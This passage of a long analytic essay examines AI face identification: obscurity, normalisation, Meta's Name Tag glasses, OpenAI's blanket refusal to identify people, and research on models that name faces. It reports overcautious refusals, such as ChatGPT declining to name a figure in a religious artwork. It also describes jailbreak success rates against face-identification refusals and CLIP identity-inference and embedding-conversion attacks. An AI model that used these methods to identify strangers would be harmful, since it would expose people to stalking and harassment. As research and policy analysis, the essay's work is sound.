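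The reply is sound but limited. A barrier that stops most harassers is worth having, but how much it helps depends on how much harassment is casual, and the argument includes no estimate of that. It also depends on whether a more determined person identifies the stranger first, because that person can publish the name for everyone else to use. When millions of people have watched a video of a woman shouting in a shop, one of them will probably make the effort, so the difficulty of identifying her protects her very little. The woman on the train has only one man looking for her, and if he gives up, nobody else will continue the search. Obscurity is therefore most valuable to people whom no determined searcher is trying to identify, which on any given day is nearly everyone.

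Another objection is that difficulty also protects people who ought to be found. The activists who identified ICE officers would say that they were holding public officials to account, and a reporter might need a face search to expose a fraudster. Surden acknowledged that structural constraints block harmless and even desirable conduct as well as harmful conduct. His theory can help predict which protections a new technology will remove, but not whether they should be restored. In *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), Hartzog and Selinger recommended restoring some of the difficulty of government surveillance by adding friction and inefficiency, for instance through warrants or encryption.

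An assistant's refusal to name a stranger is friction of this sort, except that a company chooses it and can withdraw it. Surden advised that whatever replaces an accidental barrier should be more precise, blocking the harmful conduct and allowing the rest. A refusal that also prevented a blind man from recognising his own sister would not be precise enough.

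## The case that a mainstream launch would make face identification normal

Surden counts social norms, along with prices and physical obstacles, among the things that restrain people. Some people who know about PimEyes may avoid it because looking up a stranger's face seems creepy. If Meta or Google offered face identification as an ordinary feature, those people might decide it was acceptable. The launch could therefore cause harm even if it made searches no cheaper, faster or more accurate.

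Suppose a man uses PimEyes to identify a woman he has seen at his gym. Today he would probably not tell his colleagues, because they would think less of him. If several of them wore glasses that identified people by their faces, he might mention the search over lunch, and one of them might try PimEyes too. The search would be no faster than before, but fear of disapproval would no longer discourage either of them from making it.

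After a mainstream launch, competitors might also add face identification to avoid selling the weaker product, and legislators might find it harder to ban something that millions of voters used every day.

Three US senators, Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, made a version of this argument in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published in March (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026). They warned that face-recognising glasses risked "accelerating the normalization of mass surveillance" at a time when federal agencies were already using similar tools on protesters. They also wrote that the glasses would make doxxing easier, which repeats the argument from effort. Researchers could test that argument by timing searches, but to test the claim about normalisation they would need evidence of what people think of such searches.

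In April a coalition of 75 American advocacy groups went further. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), they called a consumer release "a red line society must not cross" and wrote that no opt-out or design change could resolve their concerns. They relied mainly on direct dangers such as stalking, but their rejection of safeguards is easiest to understand if part of the harm comes from people accepting face identification as normal. An opt-out may protect the person who uses it, but it doesn't stop everyone else from getting used to scanning and being scanned.

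Some of this harm would occur without a search. A woman might skip a union meeting because she assumes that any passer-by wearing smart glasses can find out her name, even if nobody there would have looked her up. Other harm would come from people who search on PimEyes because the assistant has made them more comfortable with identifying strangers. Counting only misuses of the assistant would leave out both kinds of harm.

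If this argument is right, the first well-known company to launch face identification would do most of the damage, because each later launch would change attitudes less. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have a reason to keep refusing to identify faces even if their refusals stop no determined stalker, but that reason would weaken once several large competitors offered it.

### Restraint at Google and Facebook

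Google and Meta could have offered face search years ago. Kashmir Hill told Allyn that both had already developed powerful face search engines. By her account, Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that face search was the only technology Google had built and decided to hold back, because it would be too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's. Woodrow Hartzog, the co-author of the work on obscurity, thought it revealing that large companies had stayed out "even when there's so much money to be made".

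Facebook was less consistent. For years it ran a system that recognised faces in uploaded photographs so that users could tag their friends. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced it would shut the system down. It said face recognition could help in particular cases, but that it had to weigh these against "growing concerns about the use of this technology as a whole". According to Biometric Update's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, Meta also promised to delete more than a billion face templates.

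Meta had legal as well as ethical reasons to stop. It paid $650 million to settle an Illinois class action over face tagging, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, in a privacy case that partly concerned face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that Meta gave up face recognition only after facing such consequences. The sums make that plausible, although the largest payment over face data alone, $1.4 billion to Texas, came three years after the shutdown.

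This history is some evidence against the normalisation argument. Meta, a household name, launched face recognition on an enormous scale, yet the practice remained open to challenge, and Meta withdrew it and paid large sums. But the system helped people label friends in their own albums, which is a much milder use than naming a passer-by, so the fact that it didn't make face search respectable is only weak evidence about what a bolder product would do. Meta's withdrawal also did not last long.

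### Meta's plans for Name Tag

The New York Times revealed Name Tag in February 2026, in a report reprinted as Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). Meta had considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical concerns. By early 2025 it was discussing how to release the feature. In an internal document from May 2025, Meta acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and proposed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack the company would be busy with other things.

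The memo is good evidence that Meta didn't think the public already accepted face identification in 2025. If it had, it would have had little reason to time its launch around the critics.

Three people involved told the newspaper that Zuckerberg wanted the feature partly to set Meta's glasses apart from devices that competitors such as OpenAI were expected to make. If face recognition helps sell glasses, those competitors will have a reason to copy it. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of their glasses in 2025.

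Meta was also working on glasses with what it called "super sensing", which would run their cameras and sensors continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day. The glasses might, for instance, remind wearers of a task when they saw a particular colleague. This could change habits more than a button would, because wearers might never decide to look someone up, as PimEyes users must.

The same report described weaker privacy checks inside Meta. Under its settlement with the FTC, the company has to review every new or modified product for privacy risks. In January 2025 it relaxed the process and limited how long a review could take. Andie Millan, a director of risk review for the division that makes the glasses, told staff the changes would "push the bounds" of the settlement.

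The privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote to the FTC and state attorneys general as soon as the report appeared. In late March it joined 63 other organisations in a letter to Meta, EssilorLuxottica and various officials. The senators and the 75 groups sent their letters in the same weeks.

On 4 June WIRED reported that much of Name Tag was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the Meta AI app, which connects to the glasses and has more than 50 million downloads. Meta had added the core components as early as January but had not switched them on, while telling the public that it was still thinking the matter through, according to the summary in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026).

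Three models would detect, crop and encode each face in the usual way, but the app would search a gallery stored on the wearer's phone. It would alert the wearer if it found a match. According to Biometric Update, WIRED concluded that the app would download the gallery's templates from Meta's servers.

More troublingly, The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reported that the system would crop and index faces it failed to recognise and keep them on the phone for later processing. A wearer who walked through a station could therefore have collected pictures of hundreds of strangers without trying to identify any of them. Meta described the feature to users in much friendlier terms. In a version of the text from May, it called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

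Meta's spokesmen disputed the story in different ways. Andy Stone, the company's head of communications, declined before publication to explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Bosworth called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". Ryan Daniels, another spokesman, said the code was only evidence that Meta was exploring such features, that "nothing has shipped to consumers", and that Meta was "not building a central face database". Daniels's account fits the facts best, if "shipped" means switched on. Stone's is hard to reconcile with three working models and an alert for the user.

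The next day Meta released an update that removed nearly all of the face identification code. EFF, which had confirmed the original findings by static analysis (examining a program's code without running it), found that the update had apparently removed the models, alerts and databases. The Next Web reported that a few fragments survived, including an inactive link to a recognised person's profile. Meta did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to before the story came out. The following Monday Stone called the feature "purely exploratory", and Social Media Today reported that Bosworth confirmed to an interviewer in July that Meta was still considering it.

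In September two fathers, one in Illinois and one in California, sued Meta with their children in federal court in Illinois. They allege that Meta took photographs from Facebook and Instagram, including pictures of people with no account, and computed face templates from them to train Name Tag and supply it with faces. Their case concerns what Meta did to build the feature, so it does not depend on whether Meta launches it. They rely partly on a Meta patent application for glasses that compare faces with profile and tagged photographs. Biometric Update pointed out that the application does not prove that Meta built the system.

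They also make the broader claim that training Meta's image generators, Emu and Muse Image, on photographs of faces leaves biometric information in their parameters, the numbers that a model learns from data. No court has accepted this claim, and it would matter well beyond Meta if one did.

The Illinois claims rest on the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting face templates. It provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If a court found Meta negligent towards, hypothetically, a million people in Illinois, the company would owe them $1 billion. Rivals considering a similar feature would have to consider damages of this size. But the court has not yet certified any class, so it is uncertain whether the plaintiffs can sue for anyone else.

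PetaPixel's *Meta Hit With Class-Action Lawsuit For Allegedly Using Instagram Photos* quotes Meta's reply that the suit "is without merit and misrepresents our work". The company repeated that it had made no final decision, promised full transparency about any release, and said it was not building a "universal face database". Neither that phrase nor Daniels's earlier "central face database" rules out a separate gallery of the wearer's contacts on each phone, which is roughly what WIRED described. Meta had not launched Name Tag by December 2026.

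### Whether attitudes have already changed

One reply to the normalisation argument is that face recognition is already ordinary. People unlock their phones with their faces many times a day, and US airport security officers use face scans to confirm who passengers are. If attitudes have already changed, a launch by Meta could not change them much further.

Phones and airports use verification, a one-to-one comparison, and the person scanned usually knows about it and gets something in return. Somebody can be happy to unlock her phone this way and still object to a stranger using her face to find out her name. These uses may make the word "faceprint" less alarming, but that doesn't mean they have made people more willing to identify each other.

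Police use of Clearview AI is a closer comparison, because it identifies people who haven't agreed to it. Government and consumer use of face identification could also each make the other look ordinary. The US Department of Homeland Security has proposed spending $7.5 million on glasses that would let immigration officers identify people on the spot, according to Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*. Ten Democratic senators demanded in May 2026 that the department abandon the plan. But police use is poor evidence of what people would accept from one another, because many accept things from police officers that they would resent from a neighbour, such as a demand to see identification.

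PimEyes may be less disreputable than the argument assumes. Allyn reported in 2023 that people were posting TikTok videos in which they used it with other tools to identify strangers, such as a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert, and that some of these videos had many millions of views. So part of the public already treated identifying strangers as entertainment. But people who watch such a video don't necessarily approve of it, and even someone who enjoys it might be upset to appear in one.

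Camera glasses partly test whether popularity removes stigma, since millions of people now own a pair, but the evidence is anecdotal. In *Inside the race to make non-creepy smart glasses* (Zwieglinska, 2026), a 22-year-old marketing coordinator says he assumes that anyone in Ray-Ban Meta glasses is recording, and that his friends greet people in chunky black frames with "Hey, Meta", but he would consider wearing a pair on a night out. A 20-year-old student who had advertised the glasses said she would avoid the camera if someone else wore them near her. PetaPixel mentions the nickname "pervert glasses".

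These stories suggest that sales can rise faster than acceptance. The student accepts the glasses as a wearer but dislikes them as a bystander, so a survey of owners would give a more favourable result than a survey of people on the street. Meta's glasses don't recognise faces, so even a large, careful survey about them would measure attitudes to recording, which may differ from attitudes to identification.

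A survey experiment would come closer to testing the argument. Researchers could describe a man who uses an app to find out the name of a woman in a café. They would tell half the participants, chosen at random, that the app came from a small foreign company, and the other half that it came from Meta or Google. If the second group judged him less harshly, that would partly support the argument by showing that a well-known name makes people more accepting of face identification. The researchers could repeat the question after a real launch to see whether opinion had changed.

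### Whether a launch would provoke new rules instead

A visible launch might also have the opposite effect, by prompting legislators who have ignored face search to restrict it. PimEyes has a staff of about 12, and few voters have heard of it. A feature on millions of glasses would attract far more attention.

Events in 2026 give this reply some support. On 10 November an Irish parliamentary committee recommended banning smart glasses that can record people covertly, and cited Meta's reported plans for face recognition. In December, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned that some biometric features in glasses could be illegal under the EU's AI Act. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked for a common European approach, with particular attention to face recognition,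 but did not propose a ban.

EU law already limits what Meta could offer there. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing biometric data to identify individuals unless an exception applies. The AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public places applies to law enforcement, so it would not directly cover a private person wearing glasses. Other forms of remote identification can count as high-risk under the Act.

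Name Tag was only one cause of all this, and perhaps not the main one. Much of the European concern is about secret filming. In the Netherlands, the consumer association Consumentenbond is asking a court to order changes to Meta's glasses or stop their sale. It claims that the glasses send pictures with recognisable faces to Meta's servers and that the recording light stays off when a wearer asks the assistant a question. Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and the court expects to rule by 24 December. The court could rule either way without resolving any question about face identification.

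Google's behaviour so far also counts against the prediction that rivals would copy Meta. It opened orders for its camera glasses on 12 November, and its policies for Android XR, the operating system they use, prohibit face recognition and the identification of bystanders. Google says the wearer's phone obscures bystanders' faces before any picture reaches Gemini. Biometric Update found no documented control that would stop another company's app from identifying people once it had access to the camera, so the ban may depend on Google catching apps that break it. But Google evidently thought it was better to promise not to identify faces than to offer the feature first.

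The reaction to the leak is weak evidence of what would happen a few years after a release, because Meta has not launched anything. Google has not lost sales to a competitor with a better product, and legislators have not had to take a popular feature away from anyone. Bans are easier before a launch. Afterwards, blind people who used the glasses to recognise their friends would have a strong claim to keep them, and Meta would have customers as well as lobbyists on its side. However, Facebook's tagging system had been in use for years, and lawsuits and public concern still helped to end it.

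Meta, however, used the existence of small services to make its own plans look less unusual when it said that similar products "already exist in the market." A competitor could later use Name Tag in the same way. The senators and campaigners would then have to explain why they wanted to stop one company from selling what several others already sold. A ban on all such services would avoid that problem, but it would need more political support than a campaign against one unreleased feature.

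The clearest test would be whether PimEyes gained or lost searches after Meta or another large company launched face identification. Searches should fall if people simply moved to the easier tool, but they might rise if the launch made face identification more respectable, particularly if the new feature recognised only the wearer's acquaintances and left users wanting to look up strangers. A rise would not be proof, since news coverage of the launch would also advertise PimEyes. Researchers could therefore ask people who knew about the site before the launch whether they had become more willing to use it.

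Other signs would take longer to appear. Google might drop its ban within a year or two of a successful launch by Meta, or keep it and advertise the difference. If Meta released the feature in the United States but withheld it in the EU because of the GDPR, researchers could compare how attitudes and proposed laws changed in each place. The two already differ, so researchers would need baseline surveys taken now, while no large company has released such a feature.

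## The case that the risk depends on who can be identified

An assistant might be able to identify only certain people, such as celebrities or those in its user's photo albums. On this view, no single estimate of the added harm fits every design, so a developer or legislator should judge each one separately.

Understanding AI took roughly this position in 2023. Its author liked Google Photos, which recognises faces only within one user's library, and did not want a badly written law to forbid it. The article therefore proposed banning only the identification of strangers, so people could still use face recognition on those they already know. A reader suggested a more technical test, based on who supplies the gallery of faces to match against. The reader considered recognition fairly safe when the user supplies the gallery and very dangerous when the app does. A law could permit user-supplied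 galleries, perhaps up to a maximum number of people, and reserve app-supplied ones for police with a warrant.

### Four designs

Both proposals separate closed galleries from open search. A closed gallery holds a chosen set of people, such as the user's contacts. Open search covers anyone whose face is on the public web, with or without their consent. Closed galleries also differ from one another, so there are at least four designs to compare.

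| Whom the assistant recognises | What the user learns | What he can already use | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known public figures | A name that many people know | Captions, image search, a friend | Public figures in private moments |
| People he has labelled | Which pictures show them | Google Photos and similar albums | People he knows who want to avoid him |
| People who enrolled or are connected to him | The name of someone he may have met | Name badges, his list of contacts | Distant contacts who did not expect it |
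| Anyone on the public web | Who a stranger is | PimEyes, except for social media | Almost anyone |

Naming a public figure rarely does harm by itself, but it can make a photograph more damaging. A picture of a woman leaving a fertility clinic becomes news once somebody notices that she is a senator. A political reporter would recognise her without help, but another patient might need an AI assistant to identify her. The added harm is probably small, and it falls on people who are better able than most to defend themselves.

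When a user labels the faces in his photo album, he types the names himself, and existing software can already find his sister in his 20,000 pictures. An assistant would add more risk if it searched for the same people in new pictures or through a live camera. He would already know who they were, but he could also find out where they were and who was with them.

Limiting identification to people who have enrolled protects them more than limiting it to the user's connections. People at a conference might upload portraits so that others can greet them by name, and everyone in that gallery has agreed to be there. Someone who accepted a friend request ten years ago has agreed to much less. Galleries based on connections can also grow quickly. If everyone had 300 connections and none overlapped, a gallery of friends would hold 300 people, and adding their friends would bring in about 90,000 more,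 nearly all of them strangers to the user. Meta's idea of including strangers with public Instagram accounts in Name Tag would have come close to open search.

Most of the dispute about stalkers and PimEyes concerns open search, but blind users mainly want to know which of their acquaintances are nearby. An assistant could identify those people using a closed gallery of the user's contacts. A small gallery also produces fewer wrong matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 500 contacts would return a wrong face about once in 2,000 searches.

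### OpenAI's decision on GPT-4

OpenAI had to choose among these designs in 2023. GPT-4 had learned to recognise some people from pictures and text on the internet, although OpenAI had not built it to search for faces. In Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprinted New York Times report from that July, Sandhini Agarwal said that the model could recognise Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, but not other employees. GPT-4 therefore came with a rough version of the first design, although nobody had chosen which people it would recognise.

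OpenAI considered letting GPT-4 name well-known people unless they opted out, as Google did with its own celebrity recognition tool. The company was worried about consent laws and mistakes. Agarwal warned that GPT-4 might name the wrong technology executive when shown someone who was almost famous. She said OpenAI would accept it if the public wanted none of these features. Microsoft, which had access to the same technology, hid faces from its Bing chatbot with what it called a "privacy blur".

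When OpenAI released image input that September, it had trained the model to refuse to identify anyone, famous or not. It had tested the model on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who represented private and semi-private people. Training reduced the model's accuracy at naming them to zero. OpenAI still asked whether models should identify "public figures such as Alan Turing", the computing pioneer, who died in 1954, and whether visually impaired people should get special consideration.

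The rule was still in force in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published its system card for the newer models o3 and o4-mini. Both scored a perfect 1 when testers asked them plainly to identify someone. On adversarial requests, which try to trick a model into complying, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the older o1. If these scores are the share of requests that a model handled safely, as in the card's other tests, about one adversarial request in eight still got past o4-mini, though the name it gave may have been wrong.

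OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o, which ConductAtlas has archived, was to refuse to identify people by their voices but still name those associated with famous quotes. A user could play a well-known speech and learn who gave it, because the words were enough to identify the speaker. The equivalent for pictures would be to name a footballer from the back of his shirt but not from his face.

OpenAI distinguishes between public and private people in other contexts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that models may learn from personal information "to recognize public figures and well-known entities". OpenAI's *Consumer Privacy* says the models are built to learn about the world, "not about private individuals". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reported that the company had loosened its restrictions on generating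 images, which used to block requests for public figures. So ChatGPT might draw a politician but decline to identify the same politician in a photograph.

Users may not know about the refusal until they encounter it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including with CT scans and chess positions, but does not mention identifying people. Anthropic's rule for Claude is just as broad, while Google's Gemini has named celebrities.

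If we judge the designs separately, OpenAI's rule looks too broad, because it withholds names that are easy to find and rarely harmful. The *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a collection of complaints on the company's forum, includes a case in which ChatGPT refused to name the figure in a well-known religious artwork, saying it would not identify real people, "including religious or historical figures". This is one complaint, taken from Reddit, but nobody's privacy was at stake. The better defence of a rule without exceptions is that many living people are hard to classify.

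### People who are neither clearly public nor private

An assistant that identifies only celebrities should not name people who were briefly in the news or who appeared in the background of a story, but open face search could expose both. Suppose a man pulls a child out of a canal and gives one interview. His town knows his name for a week, but five years later he is a stranger again. A company could take him off a list of public figures, but it could not easily remove him from a trained model. Other people appear in the news without being its subject. A reporter for GZERO Media searched for his own face on PimEyes and in less than a minute found himself, unlabelled, in the background of someone else's interview.

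Fame is a poor test of whether voters have a good reason to know who someone is. GPT-4 mainly recognized people with a Wikipedia page, so it would probably have missed a county councillor in her public role at a planning meeting. A resident who wants to know which councillor opposed a bypass can look through the portraits on the council's website. An assistant that searched only those portraits would save him a few minutes without exposing anyone else. But he could also use it to identify the councillor from a photo taken at the swimming pool, where she has no public role.

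Identifying police or immigration officers is more contentious, as the dispute over PimEyes and ICE showed. Few officers are famous, so an assistant would generally need open search to find them. It could not limit that search to officers, because a user could crop out a uniform or claim that a woman in ordinary clothes was an agent. People can complain about an officer without identifying the officer's face if the officer displays a badge number.

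An assistant that names only public figures, and only by their public names, could still expose a performer who uses a stage name. If a fan uploads a publicity photograph, giving only the stage name keeps her legal name private. But a parent at her child's school may already know her legal name, and if he uploads a photograph he took of her there, the assistant would tell him the stage name he didn't know. This may be only a nuisance for an actress, but it could lead to harassment or the loss of a job for someone who has appeared in pornography.

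A celebrity's young daughter may appear in hundreds of captioned pictures, so a rule based on the amount of coverage would count her as a public figure. A rule based on whether someone had sought office or an audience would not, which seems fairer, since she did not choose the attention. The company would then have to reconsider her status if she took up acting.

An ex-partner is difficult for a different reason. A man may have hundreds of labelled pictures of a woman who has left him, and her number may still be in his phone. The law that Understanding AI proposed would let him use face recognition on her because he knows her, and its reader's test would allow it because he supplied the pictures. He doesn't need her name, but if an assistant could check every picture her friends post, he might learn where she goes and whom she is seeing. Although she could withdraw from a gallery that required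 enrolment, she couldn't delete the labels in his album. Limiting the tool to the album would protect her better, but it would also prevent a blind man from using it to recognise friends in the street.

### Drawing the line from a face

Soon after OpenAI announced its rule, users of its forum argued over whom the rule should cover. In the thread *Person identification evaluations*, one user complained that the restriction applied even to prominent people who had died. Another asked who would decide which people were prominent enough, and thought that refusing to identify anyone would be simplest and most effective.

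A face does not show whether its owner is famous, so an assistant using open search would have to identify everybody before it could decide whose names to withhold. An assistant with a fixed list could instead compare a photograph with templates of, say, 50,000 politicians, athletes and actors, and give no name if none was close enough. The list would include no private people, and those on it could ask to be removed, as Google allowed.

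Somebody would still have to write the list, but it could be short, because leaving out a minor celebrity would do little harm. The assistant would also have to compute a template from each private person's face it checked, which could require consent in some places. A model that names people from what it learned in training has no list. Its developer could add a step that checked each name against a list before the user saw it, but a user who tricked the model might get around that too.

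### What a refusal gives away

A selective refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose an assistant said "I don't know" when it failed to recognise someone, and "I can't name private people" when it succeeded. The user would learn from the second answer that the person was recognisable, which might encourage him to try PimEyes. Even that hint could endanger a woman living under a new name.

The developer could fix this by using the same words in both cases, so the user would learn only that the assistant had no public figure to name. Refusing to identify anyone reveals even less, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's rule.

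Comparisons between photographs are harder to make safe. If an assistant will say whether two pictures show the same person, a user can compare a stranger's photograph with each of the 40 portraits on a company's staff page and find the stranger's name. This is a good reason for OpenAI's 2023 decision to refuse such comparisons, although the refusal also blocked honest uses. The reader's test has the same problem, since users can supply pictures of strangers as easily as pictures of friends. A limit of a few hundred people would prevent a user from loading a large part of Instagram, but the staff page would still fit within it.

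### Closed galleries that grow

Critics of closed galleries can argue that the galleries will not stay closed. The software that computes a template works the same way for a friend and a stranger, so a company could extend identification from friends to strangers by adding templates. Meta already has the photographs to do this. The change might also be easier to introduce once customers were used to seeing names beside their friends' faces.

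Defenders can answer that a company can also drop a refusal, so an assistant that names nobody today might still name people later. The risk of expansion depends on how likely a company is to widen the gallery and whether outsiders would notice. If each user fills a gallery that stays on the phone, the company would have to change the app before it could search for strangers, and researchers might find the change, as they found Meta's unreleased code. A gallery on the company's servers could grow without any visible change to the app. The risk is therefore greater for Meta, which has a social network full of faces and a reason to use them, than for a small firm whose app recognizes only the friends a blind user has added.

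## Whether a model can name a face without searching for it

GPT-4 could name some faces in 2023, although OpenAI had given it no gallery to search. This is parametric recognition, in which a model names a face from what its weights (the numbers it learned in training) have retained. Clearview AI and PimEyes use retrieval-based face search, which compares a face template with a gallery. If parametric recognition covered ordinary people, every assistant that accepts pictures would contain a rough substitute for PimEyes, and only the assistant's refusals would stop people from using it. Those refusals prevent much less if parametric recognition covers only celebrities.

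### How a name gets into a model

The process starts when developers collect enormous numbers of captioned photographs from the web. Many websites attach a short description to each picture for people who use screen readers, and the description often includes a name. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and descriptions from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. Its download software blurs faces unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues estimated that the software misses at least 100 million pictures of real faces, and that at least 136,000 pictures in the collection show people's CVs.

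Companies often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT or Gemini learned from CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used to train image generators. Pictures of ordinary people with their names attached are therefore probably common in training data, though this doesn't show that a model retains them.

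The next component is an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, pairs an image encoder with a second network that does the same for text. Training moves each picture's numbers closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To find the best name for a photograph x, a user can compare it with a phrase z for each candidate, such as "a photo of Jodie Foster":

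s(x, z) = (I(x) · T(z)) / (|I(x)| |T(z)|)

Here I is the image encoder and T the text encoder. Face search systems use the same cosine to compare two lists of numbers, but here one of the lists comes from words. If dozens of captioned photos pair a woman's name with her face, her name may get the highest score.

A chatbot adds a language model, which receives the encoder's output along with the user's question and writes a likely answer. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the steps between input and answer by translating a model's internal numbers at successive layers into the nearest words. In Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, some of the words for a celebrity's face indicated who he was or which group he belonged to.

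A model can develop this ability without anyone designing it. Engineers train a dedicated face recognition network only to tell people apart. A model trained on captions learns to do this only where it helps match pictures with text, so a caption such as "woman running in the rain" doesn't teach it to distinguish her from other runners.

### How it differs from searching a gallery

A searchable database of faces can cover anyone who appears in one picture. PimEyes doesn't need that picture to have a caption, but a model needs to see the name beside the face in training, usually many times. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 190,000 English Wikipedia entries contain structured information about a person. A model that recognised all of those people would cover about one person for every 16,000 faces in PimEyes' database of nearly 3 billion.

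PimEyes can add a face to its index when its software finds a new page. A model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again, so the model won't be able to name someone who became famous last week.

It is also harder to delete a person from a model than from a gallery, whose operator can simply remove her templates. A model has no separate entry for her, so its developer can only train it to refuse or try to make it forget her, without being sure that every trace has gone. Removing her from the training data helps only with future models. People can search CommonPool for their own information and ask for its removal, but as Hong and colleagues point out, they would first have to know that they were in it. Users had already downloaded the DataComp collections 2.2 million times. A woman who took her pictures off the web in 2023 might therefore disappear from PimEyes but still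 leave a trace in a model.

The two methods also give the user different evidence. PimEyes lets users compare the faces and read the pages where they appear, whereas a model returns only a name, which they would have to look up and check against other pictures. A model that misidentifies a face may also give the wrong name with no sign of uncertainty, while a failed search returns lookalikes or nothing.

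### The attack on CLIP

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested systematically whether names stay in the weights. Their "identity inference attack" is meant to reveal whether a model's training data included a particular person. The tester needs her name and up to 30 photographs of her. He adds her name to a list to make 1,000 names, and inserts each one into 21 phrases, such as "a photo of [name]". For each phrase, CLIP picks the name that best fits each photograph. If it picks her real name most often for at least one phrase, the tester concludes that she was in the data. A random guess would be right for one photograph in a thousand.

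They first tried the attack on models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures. To avoid easy cases, they used only people named in fewer than 300 captions, which left 144 people who were in the data and eight who were not. The attack detected more than 69 per cent of the first group and wrongly flagged no one in the second, but eight people are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

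In a second, better-controlled experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained 18 models on a smaller set of 2.8 million pairs, to which they had added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities. They left out another 100 celebrities for comparison. With 75 training pictures per person, the attack detected more than 95 per cent of the people included and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the others.

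They also varied the number of pictures. In the smaller set, the attack detected about two people in three with ten pictures each, and 24.9 per cent with a single picture. In LAION-400M, which is about 140 times larger, it detected about three people in five with 25 to 50 pictures each. A similar detection rate therefore needed only a few times as many pictures. The comparison is rough, because the models also differed in size, but it suggests that people with few pictures don't simply become undetectable as training sets grow.

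Many people who are not famous, such as academics who speak at conferences or councillors who open libraries, have 25 captioned pictures online. So the result is more worrying than a test on film stars might suggest. But the attack is much easier than naming a stranger. It uses 30 photographs of a person and a list of 1,000 names known to include theirs, whereas the man on the train has one photograph and no such list. Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested only public figures, because they did not want to violate anybody's privacy. Private people may be harder to detect, for instance because they share their names with others.

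Some misusers would have a shortlist, though. A man might know that a woman works at a firm whose website names 200 employees but shows no portraits. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, describe a method that he could apply to such a list. They took templates from dedicated face recognition models and converted them into the kind of numbers that CLIP uses:

c = (a − m₁)W + m₂

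In this formula, a is the face template, c is the converted version, m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two kinds of numbers, and W is a table of weights that a computer can work out in a few seconds. The researchers could identify well-known people by comparing the converted template with a list of names, without a gallery of faces. They calculated W from pictures of 350 celebrities and tested it on 150 others, so the link between face and name must have come from the model trained on captions. If that model had never seen a captioned picture of any of the 200 employees, the man could do no better than guess using this method.

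### How retention falls with fame

Alper and colleagues tested the reverse, whether models can generate a person's face from their name. They gave four image generators the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and used face recognition software to compare the results with real photographs. The likeness tended to be closer for more famous people, as measured by page views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

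They also invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, and tested whether the generated pictures revealed which name was real. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the four generators scored between 0.84 and 0.95 for the more famous half of the people. For the least-viewed tenth, they scored between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance. Even those people have Wikipedia pages, so the generators probably retain most other people's faces less well. But drawing a face from a name is a different task from naming a face, and a chatbot might be better at naming.

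A study of text found a similar pattern. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) gave 36 models people's names and occupations, asked about them, and counted only specific, correct facts that were not in the question. Nearly all the models could give such facts about Nobel laureates. On average, 40 per cent could do so for a working researcher, 12 per cent for a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad and 9 per cent for someone listed as an author of GPT-5's system card. These are accomplished people with some presence online. A model that has retained no fact about someone is unlikely to have linked her name to her face, although a fashion model with many captioned photographs and little written about her could be an exception.

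### Naming tests on newer models

Shahgir and colleagues asked several open-weight models, "Who is the person in this image?" From one photograph of each celebrity, they used an image generator to make four new images with different clothes, hair, poses and lighting. This kept the models from relying on a familiar outfit or a famous picture, but some failures may be due to generated images that didn't look enough like the celebrity.

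The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, an open-weight model family, did very badly when shown 21 famous people four times each. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once. It twice mistook Lionel Messi for Ronaldo, and it never recognised Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan or any of the seven members of the Korean band BTS. Of its 84 answers, 9 were correct, 65 were wrong names, and 10 were statements that it could not identify the person. It was prompted to reply only with a sentence containing a name, which probably encouraged guessing.

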